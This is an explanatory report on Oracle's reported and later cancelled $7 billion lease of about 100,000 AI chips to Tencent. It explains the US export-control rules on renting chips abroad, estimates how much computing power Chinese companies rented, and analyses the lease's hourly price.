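# Oracle's cancelled $7 billion lease of AI chips to Tencent

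## What US export rules said about chips rented abroad, 2022 to mid-2026

In early November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Oracle, an American software and cloud computing company, had cancelled a lease of advanced AI chips to Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging service WeChat. The lease covered about 100,000 chips and was worth $7 billion, according to *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). It was to run for five years, according to *Oracle reportedly cancels $7 billion Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure* (TechNode, 2026). Twelve days after the Financial Times report, the US Commerce Department released a rule requiring a licence to supply such computing power to Chinese companies on a large scale.

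Before that rule, US law kept most Chinese companies from buying the most powerful American AI chips. They could still rent those chips in a third country, and for years the responsible agency treated such rentals as outside its regulations because of how the regulations define an export.

### Exports, reexports and transfers

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and its current authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

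A licence requirement under the EAR applies to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. An export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. A reexport sends the item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. All three must involve an item, which can be hardware, software or technical information.

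Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in a foreign factory is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it is the product of certain US technology or software. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, relies on factories in Taiwan, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still has authority over a shipment of its chips from Taiwan to Malaysia.

In October 2022, BIS used these powers to restrict China's supply of AI hardware. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added two entries to the list of controlled goods, 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers and components that contain them. Exporting or reexporting these items to China, or transferring them within China, now required a licence, and most applications faced a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS would refuse them by default. BIS gave mainly military reasons,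 writing that Chinese forces were using advanced computing to speed up planning and logistics, run autonomous systems and improve calculations for nuclear and other weapons. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The rule also required a licence for certain items intended for a "supercomputer" in China. This was an end-use control, which depends on what the buyer will do with an item.

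These controls were tied to Chinese territory, so a Chinese company could have a Singapore subsidiary take delivery there. BIS acted against that route a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. It requires a licence to supply any company headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The requirement also covers any company whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, is headquartered in one of those places. Supplying a Shenzhen company's Singapore subsidiary therefore requires a licence wherever the subsidiary takes delivery, and the application faces the same presumption of denial. BIS said in a press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), that the purpose was to stop companies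 from obtaining controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches.

The 2023 rule also extended the controls to all 22 countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). It required licences for a further set of countries through which BIS thought chips might be diverted, but BIS would presume approval for those unless the recipient had a parent company from China or another D:5 country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were not in this second set.

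### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

BIS's 2022 test for advanced chips combined computing performance with the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. A chip that fell short on either count escaped control, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with a slower connection. In 2023 BIS dropped connection speed from the test. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that BIS also replaced the older formula, "bits x TOPS", with a single measure of performance, total processing performance (TPP).

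TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI models in 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The formula multiplies by bit length because a chip processes short numbers faster than long ones. The H100 performs roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, about half as many as on 8-bit numbers, and 990 times 16 again comes to about 15,800. If the results differ, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises an 8-bit figure twice as large as the one used in this calculation, which assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. BIS excludes that shortcut.

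The main threshold is 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. BIS added a second test, "performance density", which relates TPP to the chip's area. Without it, a manufacturer could have sold smaller chips, each under 4,800, and customers could have combined more of them.

### Why renting needed no licence

If an American cloud company had ordered several thousand H100s in 2024 for a data centre it owned in Malaysia, the shipment would have been a reexport of a controlled item. Whether it needed a licence would have depended first on the destination and then on the recipient. Malaysia was not on the list of destinations that required a licence, and the recipient was headquartered in the United States, so the company could have received the chips without one.

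A Chinese company then signs a chip lease, a contract to use chips that the cloud company keeps in its own building. The Chinese company's engineers use the chips by remote access, logging in from China to send data and instructions and receive results. The chips stay in Malaysia, and the customer never takes possession of them.

BIS had taken a position on computing time itself long before anyone rented chips to train large AI models. In October 2008 it received an enquiry about companies that let customers store data or run programs on shared machines. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion, a formal answer on how the regulations apply to a set of facts. It concluded that a provider of computing capacity does not ship or transmit any controlled commodity, software or technology to the user, but performs a service that is not subject to the EAR. *Cloud Computing* (2013), a guide for cloud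 companies by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, added that a provider in the United States is generally not even the exporter of the data its users place on its machines and retrieve. In November 2014 BIS restated its conclusion in a second opinion, about software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it.

BIS had ordinary business computing in mind in 2009, but the argument applies as well to 100,000 AI chips as to a payroll program, because it does not depend on how much capacity the customer rents or how powerful the processors are.

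Under the 2009 opinion and the 2023 rule, a Chinese cloud company needed a licence to fill its own data centre in Malaysia with H100s, and BIS would presumably refuse it. The company could still rent the same number of H100s from an American company nearby without anyone needing a licence.

This reading was open to dispute. In the 2023 rule, BIS listed the "end-user", along with purchasers and consignees, among the parties whose headquarters could bring a foreign-made chip under control. A company that occupies a whole cluster of chips for five years looks much like their end user, and a change of end user within one country is a transfer under the EAR. The 2009 opinion supports the original reading, since by its logic the cloud company remains the user of its own machines and sells only their output. The dispute was never fully settled. When BIS issued a rule on remote access in November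 2026, it also made assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, called these assertions "significant but contestable".

BIS knew about the gap in 2023. In the October rule, it asked the public what further regulation might be warranted where customers use infrastructure as a service (IaaS, the renting out of raw computing capacity) to develop large AI models with "potential capabilities of concern". It also asked cloud companies how they would recognise such customers and what compliance would cost. Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023), another law firm's analysis, described this as a gap that BIS acknowledged in its ability to regulate the training of AI models.

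Some specialists advised BIS not to close the gap. *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gave three reasons. First, the headquarters test already covered the most worrying case, Chinese cloud companies with data centres abroad. Second, few Chinese organisations were likely to be seeking controlled chips from American cloud companies, at least while the difference in computing performance between China and the rest of the world stayed small. Third, if BIS imposed a ban, customers would turn to non-American suppliers, China would work harder at self-sufficiency, and the United States would no longer see what Chinese developers were doing.

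The second reason was the weakest, and CSET's own wording made it conditional. Each new generation of chips that China could not buy widened the performance gap and made renting more attractive. A single reported contract for 100,000 chips is hard to reconcile with a "minimal" problem. The argument about costs has held up better and was still in dispute in 2026.

### Attempts to close the gap

In its first move on rented chips, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. The proposal was based on emergency powers over malicious cyber activity and was separate from the export rules. It would mainly have given the government customers' names and warnings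 about such training. A Chinese company that identified itself honestly could ordinarily have kept renting.

Two and a half years later, on 26 June 2026, the congressmen Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), Gottheimer complained that adversaries were getting round the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". Voluntary reporting would have added much less if the compulsory scheme of 2024 had been in operation.

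The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The United States' closest allies could have imported freely, while most other countries would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Large cloud companies could have applied for separate authorisations with their own limits. Fewer chips in Southeast Asia would have left fewer for anyone to rent there. The rule also placed controls on certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which a customer has to take home after training.

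In May 2025, before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it and would replace it. Morrison Foerster attributes the reversal to protests from industry and from US partners and allies. No replacement appeared for eighteen months, and the abandoned text stayed in the regulations. According to the same firm, this left companies unsure about the parts of the rule that restated older BIS guidance. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed the rule in November 2026.

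BIS did issue something else in May 2025. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that training an AI model for a Chinese company could, in some circumstances, already require a licence. The guidance relied on existing "catch-all" controls, which apply to any item or service that supports weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It described three situations:

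- A seller ships chips to a cloud company, knowing that the cloud company will use them to train models for a party with its headquarters in China or another D:5 country.
- A cloud company already has the chips, and their end use or end user changes so that they now serve to train such models.
- A "U.S. person", meaning an American citizen, resident or company, provides support or performs a contract that may assist such training.

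In the second situation, the guidance came close to treating a lease as a transfer within a country. But all three situations also required "knowledge" that the model would serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. A Chinese internet company training a chatbot or an advertising system did not meet that condition. The guidance also dealt with training throughout and included nothing comparable on running a finished model for users.

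BIS's advice on good practice went further than the law. It told chip sellers to treat it as a warning sign if a cloud company could not affirm that its users were not headquartered in China. It recommended asking cloud companies to attest that they gave no access to advanced chips for training on behalf of Chinese parties, for any purpose. It also advised extra scrutiny of data centres of ten megawatts or more, which can hold several thousand H100s. BIS added that companies may not "self-blind", or deliberately avoid learning inconvenient facts. It said it could put a foreign company on the Entity List, which imposes special licence requirements, even if the company had broken no rule. Commercial leases remained lawful under the licence requirement, but a cautious lawyer could read this advice as a reason to turn Chinese customers away.

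The Remote Access Security Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 7 April 2025, would amend the 2018 statute so that BIS could control remote access to an item as it controls the item's export. According to Baker McKenzie, the bill's definition covers foreigners who access an item over the internet, a cloud service or another network while the item is somewhere else. The power would apply only where the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would have to write a rule before any remote access was restricted, and much ordinary cloud business might never come under one.

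The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026. The vote was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate received the bill the next day and referred it to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, where a companion bill by Senator David McCormick had been pending since 17 December 2025. Both bills were still in committee in June 2026.

It is unclear whether BIS needed the new law. CSET had thought that under existing powers the agency would have to use its controls on "U.S. persons", which cover American cloud companies but not foreign ones that own American chips. In November 2026 BIS instead made shipment of the chips conditional on whom the data centre will serve.

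### What China could buy directly

Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad, but the rules for buying them changed several times. The 2023 rule allowed Nvidia to design a weaker chip, the H20, for Chinese customers. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell them the H20 too, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales.

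The larger change concerned the H200, which has the same processor as the H100, and so the same TPP of about 15,800, but more and faster memory. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 per cent. In January 2026 BIS set out the terms, replacing the presumption of denial with a case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter has to show that sales to China will not leave American customers short, and it may not ship more than half as much of a product to China as it sells in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips first, and the government collects its 25 per cent as a tariff when they arrive for testing. The buyer must have procedures to keep out military users.

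A licence was still necessary, and in its November 2026 rule BIS still described one as required for every company with a Chinese ultimate parent. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were too powerful to qualify for the relaxed terms; the B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. China's government also limited purchases of foreign chips. In mid-2026 a Chinese company could apply to buy an H200 for use in China, subject to a quota, a laboratory test and a tariff. It could instead rent a chip more than twice as powerful in Malaysia, and US rules required no licence for that unless someone in the chain knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use.

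## How Chinese companies came to rent AI chips outside China

Chinese companies rented chips abroad because they could not get enough computing power at home. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, estimated that Chinese companies owned about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. US export controls caused much of the shortage, but the Chinese government also discouraged companies from buying the American chips that Washington still allowed.

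### The shortage at home

Until April 2025 Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H20 without a US licence. They bought about 1.5 million, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. An H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's processing power. Its fast memory makes it good for inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests), but it is poor for training new models. After Washington restricted the H20 that April, Chinese companies steadily moved training work to clusters abroad, according to a TechSpot report citing people who described the deployments to the Financial Times.

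Beijing then added its own limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. By November the government had banned foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state money, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. Washington blocked a cut-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip the same month.

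Beijing did let some foreign chips in. According to The Decoder, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, got its permission in January 2026 to import a total of over 400,000 of Nvidia's H200s. Few of these chips seem to have arrived in the following months. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) cites reports that US licences capped each customer at 75,000 chips, which would allow the three companies 225,000 in total. In March Nvidia had still not accepted US conditions on how ByteDance could use the H200s, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its count that spring because nobody had confirmed the orders. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) called Beijing's response to the H200 offer lukewarm and said China was reportedly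 considering its own import restrictions.

Chinese chipmakers could meet only part of the demand. Huawei is the largest of them, and ChinaTalk counted about 1.25 million of its Ascend chips, equal on paper to some 700,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's expected output for 2026 at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, and the share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Ordinary businesses were nonetheless moving towards domestic suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, many of whom were evaluating chips from Hygon and Cambricon, two of Huawei's smaller rivals. The companies that train the largest models had more reason to keep using Nvidia, and renting abroad let them do so without installing foreign chips in China,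 where Beijing was trying to replace them.

### How an offshore lease works

Large American cloud companies were among the first to rent AI chips to Chinese companies outside China. By 2024 ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle for use inside the United States, two people with knowledge of the arrangement told The Information. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese customers chips in data centres outside China.

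Smaller companies later entered the business, often buying hardware only after a Chinese tenant had agreed to rent it. The Wall Street Journal traced one such deal in Indonesia, which 3DTested recounts. Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia chips, first found a customer, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. The Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison then bought 32 server racks from Aivres for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. Indosat owns the machines, and INF Tech uses them remotely to train AI systems for financial and scientific work.

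The tenant's commitment makes the purchase affordable for the owner. Datasection, a Japanese company that moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure in 2024, agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. It had a three-year contract worth $406 million to set against that cost, according to MEXC. If the chips run around the clock, the customer pays

$406 million ÷ (5,000 chips × 26,280 hours) ≈ $3.09 per chip per hour.

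The contract would pay for the hardware and leave $134 million for electricity, the building, staff, interest and profit. Datasection would still own the chips at the end. The customer avoids buying the chips but commits to a long contract. Tan found that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

Before training starts, the customer has to get its data to the data center. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). A petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about three months to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but a passenger can carry it in a day. The finished model is far smaller. One with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, fills about a terabyte and would take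 a little over two hours to send over the same connection.

Once a model trained abroad is back in China, the company can run it on Chinese chips, an arrangement The Online Citizen describes as common practice. But Chinese rules bar companies from moving private data out of the country, as Fudzilla noted, so they have to train models on such data in China. Renters also have less control than owners, and Tom's Hardware listed limited allocations, queues, slow cross-border connections and little freedom to customise the system among the drawbacks of renting.

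Network delay is unlikely to prevent large-scale training on rented chips, although ChinaTalk argued that it probably does. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models in Southeast Asia. During training, the chips constantly exchange data with one another inside the same building, while the engineers in China mostly send instructions and read results. Delay would matter if a company spread one training run over several distant sites.

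### Why these countries

Before November 2026, American and local cloud companies could generally receive advanced chips in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Japan without a US licence. These countries are also close to China, and Chinese technology companies already have customers there. Alibaba and ByteDance use their Southeast Asian data centres to serve users outside China as well as to train models, according to Fudzilla, so the capacity is useful to them even between training runs.

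Malaysia's data-centre growth owes much to Singapore, which has good network connections but little land or spare power. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and developers built in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover* lists Johor, Jakarta and Osaka among the region's fast-growing hubs. In East and Southeast Asia outside mainland China, it attributes 30 per cent of demand from very large cloud companies to Chinese companies and the rest to Western ones.

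A New York Times count of buildings gives a similar proportion. At least 29 of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came from companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*. American banks, hedge funds and pension administrators had invested nearly $7.5 billion in companies with such ties by the end of September 2026. Neither figure counts rented AI chips separately. Chinese companies dominate that narrower market, according to Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*.

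### ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent abroad

ByteDance had the largest known programme. It told suppliers that it planned to spend up to $7 billion on access to Nvidia chips in 2025, according to unnamed sources cited by Data Center Dynamics. Its most important provider was Oracle, which supplies it with a large cluster in Johor. No reliable public count of the chips there exists. Outside analysts have projected that the two companies' largest joint cluster in Southeast Asia could eventually reach the equivalent of 250,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, a newer Blackwell model.

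The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance had another deal in Malaysia, where it was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install 36,000 B200s worth about $2.5 billion. Aolani was to buy them from Aivres, the same server maker that supplied Indosat, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). An Aolani spokesperson said the company was then operating hardware worth about $100 million, so the planned purchase was worth about 25 times as much. Nvidia defended such arrangements, saying that the export rules were designed to allow these clouds and that it vetted its cloud partners, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*.

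ByteDance also rented AI chips in Norway from the British cloud company Nscale. When Nscale filed for a New York share listing on 18 September 2026, it reported sales of $33.0 million for 2025 and did not name its largest customer. Five days later the Financial Times identified the customer as ByteDance, acting through a Singapore subsidiary called Spring. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, put ByteDance's share of those sales at 73 per cent, or about $24 million.

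Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, compared the Financial Times's account with Nscale's filings. The filings include a $105 million loan agreement, first signed in June 2025, to finance 2,304 B200 chips in Glomfjord, Norway. The agreement refers to a cloud contract with Spring. ByteDance's name does not appear in the agreement or the prospectus, so the evidence linking ByteDance to Spring comes from the Financial Times.

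The 73 per cent measures how much Nscale depended on ByteDance, for which $24 million was a tiny part of a reported budget of up to $7 billion. Nscale's business with Chinese companies later grew, and by December 2026 it had agreements at different stages with ByteDance, Tencent and others, worth about $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). They included a plan for Tencent to lease about 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia.

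Less is known about Alibaba. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba was training its Qwen models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres leased from non-Chinese operators. McKinsey notes that Alibaba was also expanding its own presence in Malaysia and the Philippines, partly because high-end chips were scarce in China. Neither the Financial Times nor McKinsey gives the number of chips Alibaba rented.

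Tencent's best-known chip rental before the Oracle lease was from Datasection. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent was using Datasection's B200 chips near Osaka (relayed by Benzinga, 2025). Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, confirmed only that the company had a "major customer". MEXC reports that Tencent contracts took up most of Datasection's first 15,000 chips for three years, with options to extend.

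Tan values this deal at $1.2 billion. The 15,000 chips were probably a mix of B200s and B300s, although Tan describes them all as B200s. DIGITIMES reports that Datasection ordered 5,000 B200s and planned a separate cluster of 10,000 B300s in Sydney. Part of Tencent's capacity was therefore probably in Australia, and it may have arrived late. In April 2026 Datasection warned of delays in Sydney because materials and equipment had not come on time, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*.

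### How much computing power Chinese companies rented

No public register of these leases exists. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served companies headquartered in China, and none would answer. Estimates rely on press reports, company documents and assumptions about what remains undisclosed.

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents". They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.5. The measure ignores memory, so it undervalues chips like the H20.

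ChinaTalk arrived at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents of rented computing power in the spring of 2026. It set a plausible range for each known cluster abroad, narrow for INF Tech's 2,304 chips and wide for ByteDance's in Johor. It also set ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, and a multiplier for leases that nobody has discovered. A computer then drew random values from these ranges many times over and added up each set. The median of the results is the estimate. ChinaTalk used other methods for chips inside China:

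| Source of computing power | Estimate, in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

On these figures, renting was the largest single source and increased Chinese companies' supply by more than half over what they had at home. The three domestic categories add up to about 9 per cent of the world total of 20 million, well above Epoch AI's figure of 5 per cent, so even the supply inside China is uncertain.

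In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated the total from the computing power that China's AI models and services would need, and got the same result as the first part, about 2.8 million. This match offers little support for the figure on renting, because demand does not show where the chips are. The match may also be partly luck, because Corvino assumed that 20 per cent of the chips were working at any moment, and changing that by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000.

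King instead set a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit, about 670,000 H100-equivalents, is the total of the rentals that journalists had reported. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left about 16 million, and subtracting what American AI laboratories were using left 11 million. Further deductions left at most about 9 million for anyone to rent. King thought the true figure was probably close to 670,000.

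ChinaTalk and King drew on much of the same reporting, so their similar results only weakly confirm each other. The arrangements with published chip counts (Aolani, Datasection, Indosat and Nscale's site in Norway) total about 56,000 Blackwell chips, or 140,000 H100-equivalents, some of which were still on order. Most of the rest depends on ByteDance's cluster with Oracle, which would supply more than 600,000 H100-equivalents at its projected full size.

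Large contracts could also go unreported for months. Tencent signed a lease for about 100,000 Oracle chips during 2026, nearly seven times as many as it reportedly had through Datasection, but the public learned of the lease only in October (Dina, 2026, *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*).

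## The lease Tencent signed with Oracle

The Financial Times reported the Oracle lease on 1 October 2026, the evening of 30 September in the United States. Its reporter, Zijing Wu, cited people familiar with the matter, of whom there were two according to a Thai-language summary by the news site RYT9 (2026). Reuters' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from Oracle to accelerate AI push* (2026) relayed the story the same evening and added that Reuters could not immediately verify it. Neither Oracle nor Tencent confirmed the agreement.

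### The reported terms

Tencent signed the lease earlier in 2026, according to Dina. Tencent was to use about 100,000 advanced AI chips in several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia for five years. The price was about $7 billion, and Tencent was paying about 30 per cent of it in advance. It was Tencent's largest foreign lease with an American cloud company or, according to RYT9, with any company.

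The Financial Times's sources described the chips only as advanced and not available in China, which fits both Nvidia's H100 from 2022 and a new Blackwell chip. *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* (Patrizio, 2026) pointed out that Oracle also rents out chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, so Nvidia may not have been the maker. No one disclosed the sites, the countries, the start date or whether Tencent was already using any of the chips.

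The only clue to when Tencent signed the lease is a Financial Times report, cited by RYT9, that the rent reduced Tencent's free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) in the second quarter. If the report is right, Tencent had paid part of the rent by the end of June and had presumably signed before then. The chips may not have been running yet, because owners often rely on advance payments to buy the equipment.

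After the deal collapsed in November, EconoTimes' *Oracle Drops Proposed $7 Billion Tencent AI Chip Lease After U.S. Concerns* (2026) described it as a proposal that would have given Tencent up to 100,000 chips. This seems inconsistent with a signed lease and a large advance. Both descriptions could be right if Tencent had signed a contract for capacity that Oracle had yet to deliver, but no public document shows whether that happened.

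### About $1.60 per chip per hour

Five years contain 43,800 hours. If all 100,000 chips were available around the clock from the first day, Tencent would pay

$7 billion ÷ (100,000 chips × 43,800 hours) ≈ $1.60 per chip per hour.

The advance would be about $2.1 billion. The remaining $4.9 billion, spread evenly, would come to about $82 million a month.

This was well below the market rate at the time. Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, put the hourly cost 43 per cent below the standard rate for an H100, which implies a standard rate of about $2.80. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals at smaller, specialised cloud companies stood at $2.74, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53. The cloud company Nebius charged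 even more for chips rented by the hour, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

For comparison, Tencent's earlier contracts with Datasection, most of them for three years, were worth more than $1.2 billion, according to the Financial Times as quoted by Wccftech. Even if they covered all 15,000 of Datasection's first Blackwell chips, Tencent would have paid at least $3.04 per chip per hour.

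| Rental | Chip | Price per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent from Oracle, five years | Not disclosed | $1.60 |
| Completed rentals, 16 October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 |
| Median advertised price, mid-October 2026 | H100 | $3.53 |
| Nebius, from 1 October 2026 | H100 | $4.50 |
| Nebius, from 1 October 2026 | H200 | $5.40 |
| Nebius, from 1 October 2026 | B200 | $8.50 |
| Nebius, from 1 October 2026 | B300 | $9.50 |
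| Tencent from Datasection, three years | B200 and probably B300 | At least $3.04 |

Backlist, a site that ranks links, listed a rough calculation of the hourly price per chip in a contract of similar size. At $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, the price came to about $11.50, seven times what Tencent was reportedly paying.

Older chips would explain much of the difference. Oracle would collect $70,000 per chip over five years, more than twice what an H100 cost when new. Blackwell chips would leave Oracle a much smaller margin. Oracle agreed to buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units for about $40 billion, or $100,000 each, according to Notebookcheck's *Oracle signs $40 billion deal for 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips*. Each unit combines two Blackwell chips with a general-purpose processor, so the cost is about $50,000 per chip. A Blackwell chip draws roughly two kilowatts, including its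 share of the cooling, and five years of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $8,800. That would leave only about $11,000 per chip to cover the building, network, staff and interest for five years.

Oracle had accepted poor returns on new chips before. Sun (2025), writing about the company's leaked internal figures, reported that Oracle lost nearly $100 million on Blackwell rentals in a single quarter of 2025, while older chips helped its margins. So a low price makes it more likely that the lease was for older chips, but does not rule out Blackwell.

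Short supply is a problem for the older-chip explanation. Oracle would have needed 100,000 H100s free in one region at a time when *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported that "GPU supply has gone to zero". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip that Nvidia and AMD sell for AI. If Oracle meant to buy new hardware for Tencent, it is unlikely to have ordered a model from 2022. Even older chips, such as Nvidia's A100 from 2020, would fit the price better, but they would be eleven years old when the lease ended.

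Even H100s cost more than $1.60 on the open market, so the age of the chips cannot fully explain the low price. Customers who commit to a large volume for years usually pay less than hourly renters, and Sun reported that Oracle had offered big discounts to win very large AI contracts. Prices were also rising in 2026. Nebius had charged $3.85 for an H100 before October, and Tencent had signed months earlier.

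The Datasection contracts make the discount look less extraordinary. A B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so the contracts' price of $3.04 for a B200 is equivalent to about $1.20 for an H100. By that measure, $1.60 would be a plausible long-term price for H100s, and would be a remarkable bargain only if Oracle was supplying Blackwell chips.

The reported numbers may also be only rough. At the $2.74 market rate, $7 billion would rent about 58,000 chips for five years, so the reported count would have to be far too high to explain the price gap by itself. Gradual delivery would also narrow the gap. If Oracle had installed the chips evenly over the first two years, Tencent would have received a fifth fewer chip-hours for its money, and the price would have been $2.00 per chip-hour. The phrase "as many as" 100,000 chips would fit such a contract.

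Oracle's need for cash explains much less of the discount, even though $2.1 billion in advance was attractive to a company borrowing heavily. If Oracle could borrow at 8 per cent, receiving 30 per cent at the start would make the lease worth as much to it as one for about $7.5 billion paid in equal monthly instalments, or $1.70 per chip per hour. The advance accounts for about ten cents of that hourly rate. It would justify the discount from $2.74 only if Oracle had been paying about 65 per cent interest a year.

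H100s at a bulk discount, delivered in stages, seem to fit the reported figures best. This inference is based on the price, and an error of a few tens of thousands in the number of chips would weaken it considerably.

### What 100,000 chips could train

Developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and 40 per cent of the maximum is a reasonable assumption for a large run. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so 100,000 H100s would perform

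100,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

With B200s the result would be more than twice as large.

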